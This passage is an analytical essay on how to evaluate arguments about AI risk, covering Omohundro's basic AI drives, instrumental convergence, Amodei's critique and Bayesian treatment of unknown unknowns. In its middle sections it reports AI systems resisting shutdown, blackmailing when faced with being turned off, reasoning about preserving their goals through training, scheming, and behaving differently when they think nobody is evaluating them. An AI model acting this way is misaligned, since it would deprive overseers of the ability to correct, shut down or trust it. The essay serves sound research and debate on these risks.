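Thinking about idealised reasoners also encourages what Sempere calls in-the-limit reasoning. The argument is that an arbitrarily capable system would be a great danger to humanity, so there must be some level of capability at which the danger begins. AI keeps improving and will eventually far exceed a human mind, so it will be dangerous. Sempere accepts this as a claim about the limit, but is much more doubtful when people use it to support claims about specific dangers in the near future.

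Even if we know that the probability of disaster approaches 100% as AI capability grows, we can't work out today's probability from that alone. Suppose the probability is c / (c + k), where c is capability, measured so that today's best systems have c = 1, and k is an unknown constant. As c grows, the probability approaches 100% whatever k is. But today's probability is 50% if k is 1, and 0.1% if k is 999.

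Even in the safer world, though, the probability reaches 50% once capability has grown about a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings. If capability doubles every five years, people have half a century to prepare. If it doubles every six months, they have five years, and an argument about the limit has become an argument about the near future. (The formula treats capability as a single number, which is the sort of simplification that Sempere distrusts.)

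Sempere expects long-run dangers to show up earlier in limited, less harmful forms, which would let people study those first. This prediction assumes that the danger grows fairly smoothly and that nothing hides the early signs.

### The same fault in arguments against AI

Sceptics of AI have made this mistake too. In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that AI is impossible. Gödel had shown how to construct a sentence G in any formal system that contains arithmetic, where G amounts to "there is no proof of G in this system". If the system is consistent, it contains no proof of G, so G is true. Lucas held that a machine is a formal system and could never recognise that its own G is true, whereas a person can.

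Armstrong and colleagues found that Lucas implicitly assumes a program running on a real machine is more like an ideal formal system than like a person. An ideal formal system is logically omniscient, meaning that it already contains everything that follows from its axioms. Neither real programs nor people are logically omniscient. People also contradict themselves without their reasoning collapsing, and Lucas gives no reason why a program could not do the same.

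They also asked what Lucas's argument predicts. It sets no limit on what a machine can do, so no achievement by a machine could count against it, and it is useless as a forecast of AI capabilities. The most they could extract was a weaker, testable claim: "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs". In January 2026 Amodei described AI models as beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, which is compatible with Lucas's conclusion.

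The "no free lunch" results concern prediction and search. For example, suppose a program is given the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and must predict the third. There are eight possible sequences. Whatever the first two digits are, one sequence continues with 0 and another with 1, so every rule for predicting the third digit is right exactly half the time, averaged over all eight. Bruce Edmonds built on results of this kind to show that there can be no universal intelligence, meaning one that outperforms all others in every circumstance.

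The theorem excludes almost no futures with AI, even though it sounds as if it rules out superhuman AI. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it doesn't prevent an algorithm from beating every human in every situation that a human will ever meet. The theorem averages over all possible worlds, but people live in only one, which has a great deal of structure. In a world that only ever produces the sequences 000 and 111, for example, the rule "repeat the last digit" is always right.

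Optimists have also trusted informal concepts, as the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop did when they founded the field of AI. Readers will learn little from this test if they apply it only to conclusions they dislike.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The best-known deduction about how AI will behave comes from Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, which he presented at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. He argues that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he means tendencies that will be "present unless explicitly counteracted". In the transcript of his talk, which Omohundro (2009) published as *AGI-08 Talk*, his example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers are very careful, he says, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with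 playing chess". His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An intelligent system takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal.
2. A powerful enough system can change its own software and hardware. A better algorithm helps with the goal from then on, so the system will improve itself.
3. A system that does not maximise expected utility can lose resources for nothing. A self-improving system will therefore turn itself into one that does.
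4. If its utility function changed, its future actions would serve something else, so it will protect that function.
5. A robot that someone has switched off plays no chess, so it will try to stay on.
6. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it will acquire them, without any built-in concern for whom it hurts.

The third step uses a theorem from economics. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome:

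EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions must choose as if it were maximising expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Agents that violate the conditions can be exploited. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If she will pay $10 for each move to a city she likes better, she will spend $30 on three moves and end up where she started.

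He says markets and evolution already select against inconsistency, but only where a competitor is currently exploiting it. A machine that can inspect its own design would consider every possible weakness and remove them all, unless doing so took too many resources.

Omohundro lists three exceptions in which a system might alter its utility function: the function may refer to itself, it may take up too much storage, or a new one may deter enemies by committing the system to retaliate. He also considers obvious ways to prevent self-modification, such as denying the system access to its own code or making it averse to changing itself. He argues that a capable system would try to get around these restrictions, for example by building a second agent to make the changes.

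Armstrong and colleagues distinguish the weak claim that an AI of ordinary design could end up with these drives from the strong claim that it very likely would. They regard the weak claim as nearly certain, because every change Omohundro describes makes the robot better at its original task, so nothing in its programming would prevent these changes unless its goals were unusual or specially tailored. Omohundro makes the strong claim. He told the Memphis audience that "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" would converge on this design, but that claim relies on hidden assumptions.

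### What the strong claim assumes

People are a possible counterexample to the strong claim that intelligence plus a goal produces the drives. If an AI could have any motivation that a person can have, the claim implies that intelligent people should have the drives too. Armstrong and colleagues observe that people are not expected-utility maximisers, seldom try to become more rational and often turn down powerful careers. Some even oppose the idea, as the Puritan minister John Cotton did when he warned that learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan. The strong claim therefore assumes either that advanced AI would be motivated differently from many humans, or that those humans would develop the drives if they became superintelligent.

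The second alternative is plausible. People cannot rewrite their brains, learning takes them years, and they don't live long enough to get most of the benefits. Someone who gives up an advantage for pleasure may be pursuing what she wants. The human evidence shows that drives can be weak when self-improvement is slow and difficult, but it may be quick and easy for software.

There is a larger gap between being exploitable and becoming a utility maximiser. The theorem describes consistent agents, not what an inconsistent agent will do about its inconsistency. Armstrong and colleagues give four reasons why such an agent might leave itself as it is.

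One hidden assumption is that agents can work out the expected utility of every action. This takes far too much computation, so real agents can only approximate the ideal, as Omohundro acknowledged, and collect only part of the benefit. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a result that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms. An agent with such a utility function has to choose between approximating it and obeying the axioms but doing badly by it.

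Becoming a maximiser could also be dangerous for the agent. A maximiser sacrifices anything that isn't in its utility function for the smallest gain in something that is. If an agent doesn't fully understand its own values, it may write them down incorrectly and lose some of them for good. Suppose that its inconsistencies cost it 1% of what it would otherwise achieve, and that converting itself carries a 2% chance of destroying everything it cares about. It should stay inconsistent. (That is an expected-utility calculation, and it advises the agent not to become an expected-utility maximiser.)

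An agent that could be exploited in theory may lose very little in practice. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but they don't keep paying to travel in a circle between Memphis, New York and Chicago, because they notice that they are losing money. An agent that was similarly good at limiting its losses would have little reason to become perfectly consistent. It would be circular to assume that the agent would want to eliminate even small losses, because that is how a perfect maximiser would behave, and the agent isn't one yet.

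Finally, other agents may prefer to deal with partners who are not ruthless maximisers, and a group might agree to forgo that kind of rationality to get along. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which accepts most of Omohundro's framework, holds that an irrational AI would advance almost any goal by becoming rational, provided that doing so did not cause others to treat it less favourably. Omohundro's third step is therefore weaker in a cooperative environment than in a harsh, competitive one.

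Even if the AI does become a utility maximiser, Armstrong and colleagues note that one can predict almost nothing from this alone, because some utility function fits any sequence of decisions. For example, any agent maximises a function that assigns 1 to the exact history it produces and 0 to every other history. Even the woman who circles between three cities is consistent if she values driving. To predict behaviour, one must also assume something about which utility functions real systems will have, for instance that they are much simpler than human morality. Armstrong and colleagues consider this assumption fairly reasonable, since most goals that people propose for AI are very simple.

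The last assumption is that the drive to acquire resources is strong enough to be dangerous. A system that seeks resources is a problem only if it does so dangerously, for example at the cost of human lives. Most companies seek resources without committing murder. More computers would be useful to a chess robot, but it would behave like a sociopath only if its drive to acquire them outweighed everything else in the system.

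Armstrong and colleagues still found the argument useful. Omohundro's agents can serve as a simplified model of AI, much as economists use supply and demand curves to describe simplified people. Designers can then explain how their own system differs from the model and whether the difference makes it safer. Armstrong and colleagues also noticed that critics kept proposing easy ways to remove the danger, and that defenders could point out a flaw in each one. This is some evidence for the argument, though it is stronger evidence that these solutions are flawed than that the drives are likely.

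### A goal in one sentence

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later made the argument without the theorem. He reasons that if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing no chess, you should try to avoid being turned off. He writes that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following this, yet very smart people keep arguing against it.

The logic is fine, and most of the work is done by the word "goal". → 

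A robot whose goal is to play as much good chess as possible loses something whenever anyone switches it off, but a robot whose goal is to play the game on the board well loses nothing if its owner switches it off after the game. Both robots would play the same moves, so watching them play would not show which goal either one had.

Omohundro's talk also leaves a robot's goal ambiguous. If the robot keeps an internal count of its wins, its goal could be to win games or to make the count as large as possible, which it could do without playing. An ordinary chess program only searches through possible moves, so it has no representation of the off switch and therefore no preference about it. This argument doesn't apply to a language model that can read about its own shutdown.

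The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalised Omohundro's idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Alexander Turner and colleagues later tried to prove results of this kind. In a simple example, an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the values it places on the four outcomes are random, the best one is among the three with probability ¾, so three-quarters of such agents would stay on.

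The ¾ is an average over all possible goals, but developers do not pick goals at random. The no-free-lunch results similarly average over all possible worlds, and in both cases the average may reveal little about the cases that occur. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that neither the leading informal defence of the thesis nor the theorems establish a version strong enough to support the argument for existential risk. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a form of convergence, reports the philosopher Gallow's view that random desires produce only biases towards certain choices, not guarantees. It concedes that we have "an incentive, not a prediction" if we know the direction of a pressure but not its size.

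### Amodei's objection and his alternative

The argument that Amodei criticised in January 2026 adapts Omohundro's argument to systems that learn. In this version, developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, such as writing apps and designing drugs. Gaining power helps with many of these tasks, so the model learns a general tendency to seek power, applies it to the real world and eventually disempowers humanity. No step requires the model to rewrite itself or try to avoid exploitation, so several of the objections to the chess robot example don't apply.

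Amodei replies that this is a vague argument about incentives that people have mistaken for proof. The argument depends on how a model generalises from millions of training environments, and that has repeatedly surprised developers. He singles out the assumption that a model pursues one narrow, coherent goal and chooses its actions purely by reasoning from that goal. He says Anthropic's researchers have found something much more complicated. Models first pick up many humanlike motivations or "personas" from a vast amount of human writing. Later training seems to select among those personas more than it gives the model a new goal. Later training can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model need not deduce that power would help.

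These observations come from existing models, but the argument is about more capable ones. Amodei himself says that models are becoming more coherent over long periods because longer tasks require it. The idealised goal-pursuer might therefore describe future systems better than present ones. Nobody knows whether becoming more coherent at finishing tasks also makes a model's ultimate goals more coherent.

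In place of the argument he rejects, Amodei accepts a more modest one:

- AI models develop many strange and unwanted behaviours, for many different reasons.
- Some fraction of those behaviours will be coherent, focused and persistent.
- Some fraction will be destructive, at first on a small scale and perhaps eventually on the scale of humanity.

His argument doesn't depend on a specific story about how this happens, but he gives several examples. A model might imitate the AI rebellions in science fiction, or carry a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humans deserve to die for how they treat animals. It might conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat everyone else. It might also seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, without reasoning that power would be useful.

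This argument is more robust because it relies on fewer assumptions. If one of the stories turns out to be impossible, the others remain, and the argument doesn't depend on a theorem about utility applying. It is also much less informative. "Some fraction" could mean one in ten or one in a billion, so the argument supports taking precautions but cannot by itself support a specific probability of catastrophe, whether 80% or 1%.

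### What models did in 2026

Omohundro's weak and strong claims need different evidence. A single clear case can show that something could happen, and no number of uneventful tests can rule it out. Showing that something is very likely requires evidence of how often it happens.

Evidence so far supports the weak claim. Amodei reports that in laboratory experiments Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail when faced with being shut down, and that models from other companies often did the same. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of the safety organisation Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without any prompting, about how its actions in training could shape later models, and takes this into account when deciding what to do. This resembles the fourth step of Omohundro's argument, about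 protecting goals.

The resemblance is only partial. The goals GLM-5.3 was protecting appeared to be ones it thought its developers wanted, though Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could let a model preserve bad goals. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during training. Omohundro had predicted that it would arise because a system would clarify its utility function and then defend it. He may therefore have predicted the right behaviour from the wrong mechanism. If training produced the habit, different training may be able to remove it.

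Another result bears on Omohundro's remark that he did not care what the goal was. *AutoHoney*, from Google DeepMind, found that when researchers gave models a goal, whether the models schemed depended more on having a goal than on which goal it was. This supports convergence once a model has a goal of the relevant kind, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such goals, which is the part Amodei doubts.

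The evidence so far supports the strong claim less well. Claude resorted to blackmail only sometimes, and GLM-5.3 reasons about its training only occasionally, although both are far more capable than any system that existed in 2008. If almost every sufficiently powerful system had strong drives to protect itself and its goals, we would expect to see such behaviour much more consistently.

A defender can always reply that the threshold lies higher, because Omohundro wrote "sufficiently" powerful and never said how powerful that was. A defender can also point out that Omohundro said the drives appear "unless explicitly counteracted", and developers do try to counteract them. Both replies are fair, but they make the strong claim harder to test. If defenders can answer every contrary result by raising the threshold, the claim has the same weakness as Lucas's.

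Even tests in which nothing goes wrong provide little evidence about rare failures. If a model would commit sabotage in 1% of situations like those tested, the chance of seeing none in 300 tests is about 5%, so 300 clean tests would be decent evidence against that rate. They would be almost no evidence against a rate of one in 100,000, which could still matter for a model that handles millions of tasks. Amodei's modest argument requires only rare failures, so a few hundred clean tests would hardly weaken it.

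Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI states that recognising tests has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, and Amodei reports that one of Anthropic's test models behaved worse when researchers made it believe that nobody was evaluating it. A system protecting its goals would have a reason to pass such tests, so good behaviour is weaker evidence against the strong claim than it would be if models could not recognise them. Højmark and Newman's discovery is somewhat reassuring, because they made it by reading what GLM-5.3 had written down.

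## Unknown unknowns and the chance that an argument is flawed

Armstrong and colleagues found the hidden assumptions in Omohundro's argument by asking what had to be true for each step to work. This method is good for finding missing premises, but it is unlikely to reveal mechanisms that nobody has imagined, because nothing in the argument points to them.

The forecast of an intelligence explosion involves several kinds of ignorance. Economists do not know whether r, the return to research effort, is nearer 1.2 or 1.9. This is parameter uncertainty, because the model already includes r and better data would narrow its range. Nobody knows how much training runs and other slow processes would hold back an automated laboratory, and there is hardly any data on it. This is still a known unknown, because forecasters have listed it. Anyone who predicts a vertical asymptote also assumes that the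 generation time will keep shrinking without limit, which is a hidden assumption if they don't state it.

An unknown unknown is a factor that affects an outcome but that the person predicting it has not thought of. People can't name a current example of their own, since naming the factor would make it a known unknown, but they can give past examples. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954, which the designers expected to yield between 4 and 8 megatons but which yielded 15. The designers understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and fatally irradiated a Japanese fisherman. Varying the numbers in the model would not have revealed the danger, because none of them represented the missing reaction.

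Every forecast depends on the assumption that nothing outside its model matters much. Stating that assumption doesn't reveal what the model leaves out, but a forecaster can ask how often people in a similar position have overlooked relevant factors.

### Rivals that nobody has thought of

Scientists often list the possible explanations for something, refute all but one and accept the one that remains. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that this method is reliable only if the list includes all the serious candidates, and that it usually doesn't. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

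His entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, attributes the same worry to Pierre Duhem, a French physicist. If two theorems of geometry contradict each other and one is false, the other must be true, but this doesn't hold for rival hypotheses in physics. An experiment might show that light is not a stream of particles, but that would not prove that light is a wave, because light might be something else.

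Stanford takes his evidence from the history of science. Aristotle's mechanics gave way to Descartes's, then to Newton's, then to today's, and at each stage the existing evidence also supported the later theory, which nobody had yet thought of. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarises Stanford's three detailed cases, which come from nineteenth-century research on heredity by Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. Darwin, for instance, thought that parents' features directly caused the similar features of their offspring, and didn't consider that inherited material might cause both.

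Critics have several replies. The philosopher Philip Kitcher wants to see an actual rival theory before he doubts an accepted one. Others point out that although three scientists missed these ideas, the scientific community as a whole found them fairly quickly, and that far more people are looking now. Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, accuses Stanford of cherry-picking his cases.

Ruhmkorff's own objection is that Stanford studied only theories that scientists later discarded. Each of those was bound to have had a serious rival, usually one that nobody would have thought of yet. This doesn't show that today's theories have such rivals too. If a field has few plausible theories, each past failure rules one out, so a long record of failure suggests that the current theory is probably right. But Ruhmkorff also says that someone who relies on elimination still has to give a reason to think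 that no serious rivals remain.

These objections apply more strongly to physics than to theories of advanced AI. A large community has tested physical theories for centuries and replaced many of them. The theory of transformative AI is only a few decades old, and the fairly small group working on it has had little chance to see its theories fail.

Both sides of the AI debate often argue by elimination. Someone who concludes that an intelligence explosion will happen because none of the four known frictions could stop it assumes that there are no others. Sceptics make the same assumption about routes to an explosion when they rule it out because every known route is blocked.

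### The probability of "something else"

Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them in the light of evidence, face the same problem in numerical form. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes's theorem is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

"Not H" covers every alternative, including those nobody has formulated. In remarks published in 1962 and reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician G. A. Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only if all the possibilities are included, and that we can never list every hypothesis that might explain the data. The usual remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, which states that none of the listed hypotheses is true.

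Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of that is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, for a careless one. If she first thought the two equally likely, she should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless.

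Then it occurs to her that her test strips might be contaminated, in which case every test would be positive. Suppose she would have given this a probability of one in a thousand beforehand. After the five positive tests, the probability of contamination is about 86%. She had been nearly certain because she was comparing two hypotheses that both explained the evidence badly.

She could have reserved that one in a thousand for "something else" from the start, but this would not have told her what to conclude. To apply Bayes's theorem, she also needs the catch-all's likelihood, which is the probability of five positive tests if something else is going on. That probability is 1 if the strips are contaminated and 0 if they are defective and never react. "Something else" includes both cases, along with possibilities she hasn't imagined, and she has no way to average over them. Rowbottom's *Extending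 the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who called this likelihood "utterly intractable" because estimating it would mean predicting the future of science.

Ignoring unlikely alternatives does not solve the problem. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) discusses when it is safe to do so. Suppose a theory has a prior probability of 50% and gives the evidence a probability of 1%. Its known rivals have a combined prior of 49% and give the evidence a probability of 0.01%. Leaving out the remaining 1% of prior probability makes the theory 99% likely given the evidence, but if that 1% belongs to a rival that gives the evidence a probability of 90%, the correct figure is about 36%.

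Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the catch-all's prior and likelihood undefined. The inspector then can't calculate the probability that the kitchen is careless, but she can still say that a careless kitchen is about three million times as probable as a careful one, because the undefined quantities cancel in the ratio. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, it takes its prior from the catch-all's share, and the ratios among the old hypotheses stay the same.

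This is an honest solution, but it doesn't provide the probability that most people want from a forecast. As Rowbottom argues, a hypothesis doing better than its known rivals has no obvious connection with its being true. For example, data on AI's growing share of research work might favour a fast takeover of that work over a slow one by ten to one, and still leave open how probable either is.

### Inside and outside an argument

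Decisions require an actual probability, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg propose a rougher way to get one. Let X be the event in question and let A mean that the argument about X is sound. Either X happens and the argument is sound, or X happens and it isn't, so:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Applying the multiplication rule to each term gives:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

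A report on a risk gives only P(X | A), the probability of X if the report's argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and we think the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million (0.001 × 0.001). This brings the total risk to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

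The blogger Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* distinguishes the confidence an argument gives in its conclusion from the confidence we should have once we allow for the argument being flawed. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Political scientists get confused, programs have bugs and staff swap the candidates' names, all more often than one time in a billion, so nobody should be that confident in the result. He also cites a creationist calculation that put the odds against life arising by chance at 10^4,478,296 to one. The arithmetic may well be right, but the odds don't account for the chance that the calculation had nothing to do with how life arose.

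Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three conditions. The background theory must be adequate, the model built from it must be adequate, and the calculations must be correct:

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculations)

A theory can be adequate without being exactly true. Newton's mechanics is adequate for predicting an asteroid's path but not an electron's. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth failed because of its theory, since nobody then knew about radioactive heating. The Castle Bravo estimate failed because of its model. Calculations also go wrong more often than people expect. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in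 roughly 11% of the statistical results.

To estimate how often whole arguments fail, Ord and colleagues turn to retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.001 and 0.01 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on serious flaws, because journals retract a paper only when someone notices the problem. (Some retractions are for misconduct, but most were for honest mistakes.)

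An example from physics suggests that even good arguments are wrong often enough to matter. Before physicists started a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, a safety analysis put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The analysis had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole analysis would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the risk it reported. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. Their corrected estimate was less than one in a trillion per year, so the collider still looked safe.

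Ord and colleagues apply their formula to their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong and the report's one-in-a-billion figure was right, the remaining 10% chance that their method was right would imply a risk of about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

### What if the argument fails?

The formula matters most when an argument gives an extreme answer. A small chance of a flaw hardly changes an estimate of 10%. Many arguments about AI give extreme answers (Good wrote "unquestionably"), and nobody could claim they are 99.9% likely to be sound.

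The ten-step chain with a 90% chance of holding at each step was sound with probability 0.35. Suppose the conclusion is certain to follow if all ten steps hold. Then:

P(X) = 0.35 + 0.65 × P(X | not A)

The last factor, the probability that the conclusion is true if the argument fails, can be called the fallback probability. A fallback of 0.3 gives a result of about 0.55, while a fallback of 0.05 gives about 0.38. Two people can therefore agree about every step and still disagree about whether the conclusion is more likely than not.

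Debates about AI usually concern an argument's steps. But here, a long debate that raised the argument's soundness from 0.35 to 0.45 would move the second person only from 0.38 to 0.48, still well short of the first person's starting point. The fallback has little influence only when the argument is very strong. At a soundness of 0.95, the same two fallbacks give 0.97 and 0.95.

The formula can greatly raise a confident sceptic's estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. Suppose their framework is 80% likely to be sound, which is generous for a product of ten estimates, and that someone who rejected it would put the chance at 20%. The overall probability is then about 4.3%, more than ten times their figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the framework is wrong.

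The probability one gave X before hearing the argument is often about right as a fallback. But if the argument describes one of the main ways X could happen, its failure is also evidence against X, so the fallback should be lower. Ten independent routes to X with a 10% chance each give a total of 65%, which falls to 61% if one route turns out to be closed. If the routes were less equal, losing the most likely one would reduce the total much more.

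Sempere proposed that his forecasting group, Samotsvety, should estimate these quantities separately. In one of his breakdowns, forecasters start with the probability that a model gives. They then consider whether the model is roughly correct, whether its concepts are robust enough to support a chain of inference, whether its implicit assumptions will hold, and how likely existential risk is if the model is wrong, which is the fallback. He has what he calls a weak impression that some of the most confident people skip this step and report the model's output as their own belief.

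### Which way do surprises push?

Sempere thinks that unknown unknowns "mostly delay AGI". He gives covid and nuclear war as examples of events that could disrupt supply chains. He accepts that some unknown unknowns could speed up AGI, but thinks that the higher someone's probability is, the more unknown unknowns should pull it towards 50%.

The claim about delay has some merit, because building advanced AI requires chips, electricity, money and political permission, and an unexpected event is more likely to interrupt one of these than to improve it. Large construction projects run late much more often than they finish early, for similar reasons. A theorist who reasons from premises to a date without allowing for anything going wrong will probably predict a date that is too early.

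But some surprises speed up progress. The Castle Bravo designers overlooked a source of energy, and AI researchers may be overlooking a method that needs far less computing power or a way round an obstacle that everyone takes for granted. Alexander observed in 2023 that AI had moved faster since 2017 than most people expected. If forecasters list many obstacles and assume that AI must overcome them by known methods, the surprises they miss could well be ones that make AI arrive sooner.

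The direction also depends on how someone made the forecast. A trend measured over ten years already reflects the pandemics, shortages and lucky discoveries of those years, so subtracting something for surprises of the usual kind when extrapolating it would count them twice. Only surprises worse or better than those would justify an adjustment. Sempere's examples support correcting theoretical timelines much better than they support correcting trends.

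Moving a probability towards 50% because an argument might be flawed is harder to defend. According to *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a flaw in an argument moves you back towards your prior, the probability you would hold without the argument. That prior is 50% for each candidate in a two-candidate election you know nothing about, but one in a billion for each player in a lottery with a billion players. Even learning that you had misunderstood the lottery's rules, or that someone had rigged it, would give you no reason to think a particular player had a 50% chance of winning.

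A rule that always moved probabilities towards 50% would also be inconsistent. Transformative AI might arrive before 2040, between 2040 and 2070, after 2070, or never. If forecasters following the rule were so uncertain that they gave each of these four possibilities 50%, the total would be 200% instead of 100%.

If someone is very confident, the fallback probability they would use if their argument were flawed affects only the size of the correction. Sempere met a person who gave a 96% chance of AI catastrophe by 2070. If that person's argument had a 20% chance of being flawed, a fallback of 50% would lower the estimate to 87%, and a fallback of 10% would lower it to 79%. But for someone whose argument gives 20%, with the same chance of a flaw, the first fallback raises the estimate to 26% and the second lowers it to 18%. This person can't work out which way to adjust just from knowing that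 they may have missed something.

### Cowen's appeal to radical uncertainty

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on Marginal Revolution in March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody can predict the medium-term effects of AI, just as nobody at the beginning of the printing press or fossil fuels had much idea of the changes they would bring. He recommended "radical agnosticism" instead of arguing with people who predict a high risk of extinction. On this view, extinction is a distant possibility, as is every other specific future.

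He also thinks that long arguments about the future make people too pessimistic. In his view, destroying is easier than creating, so it is easier to describe a disaster than to explain how a complicated society will hold together, and disaster sounds more convincing the longer people talk. He is especially wary of "a nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories".

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, and they would not find that reassuring.

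Alexander could not tell which argument Cowen had in mind, so he answered three. Perhaps the base rate of things that kill humanity is very low, and only strong evidence should move us away from it. But the choice of base rate is itself in dispute. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them killed everyone. There have also been about a dozen occasions, on Alexander's count, when a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one, and each time the earlier one disappeared. The first comparison suggests a risk near 0% and the second a risk near 100%. (The second is rougher than it looks, since the earlier species did not design their successors and may have died out for other reasons.)

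Or perhaps extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium from us or convert us to their religion. This doesn't make extinction 1% likely, because the outcomes may not be equally specific or equally probable, and anyone could lower the estimate by inventing more harmless scenarios. Unlikely outcomes can also add up to a substantial risk. If there are a hundred equally likely futures and humanity loses control in 20 of them, each of those 20 is a distant possibility, as Cowen says, yet the chance of losing control is 20%.

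The third argument was that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it is real. Alexander compares this to doctors saying, early in the covid pandemic, that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people. Nobody had yet done a study, so there was no evidence either way.

Alexander is right that uncertainty does not imply safety, but his rule for total uncertainty is too broad. He writes that if you have no idea whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should say 50%. That works for a single yes-or-no question with no further information. If bloxors might instead be any of nine other things, 50% is no longer the obvious answer, as he had shown years earlier with a lottery example. He estimated the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, which he says came from thinking about the question a lot and not from uncertainty alone.

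He also leaves out much of Cowen's case. Cowen argues that the relatively calm period in which most Americans have lived is ending anyway, so standing still is not a safe option. He would therefore rather have the benefits of AI, with America in the lead, than give them up to a rival. He also supports work on alignment and has funded some. This is an argument about what to do under uncertainty, and it could be right even if the risk from AI is high. But it also depends on predictions. Cowen expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which he can't foresee if nobody can foresee the medium-term effects of a radical technology.

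In the formula, agnosticism lowers the probability that anyone's argument is sound, which gives more weight to the fallback estimate. Cowen's case against the pessimists therefore depends on a low fallback estimate, which he doesn't give.

Uncertainty doesn't imply safety, but it doesn't forbid every action either, even though nobody can prove that any action is harmless. Ord and colleagues consider the fear that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. There is no plausible way for this to happen, so the world seems just as likely to end because someone did *not* drop the pencil, and the two risks cancel. For AI, people have described mechanisms for disaster that are at least plausible. It would be a coincidence if the dangers of building AI exactly matched the dangers of not building it, so someone has to estimate both.

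### Who goes looking for arguments

How well an argument has stood up to criticism helps us set P(A) only if critics have tried hard to refute it. The imbalance of effort that Sempere complains about is therefore a reason to lower P(A) for arguments that AI is dangerous, even if we haven't found a particular mistake in them.

A member of his forecasting group compared the situation to Christian apologetics. There are far more full-time apologists than full-time anti-apologists. Many apologists sincerely feel that they win their debates, because they have spent years preparing answers to objections that their opponents made up on the spot. Similarly, someone who hears the case for AI risk and thinks it absurd is unlikely to spend years writing a refutation, so the strongest sceptical argument may never get written.

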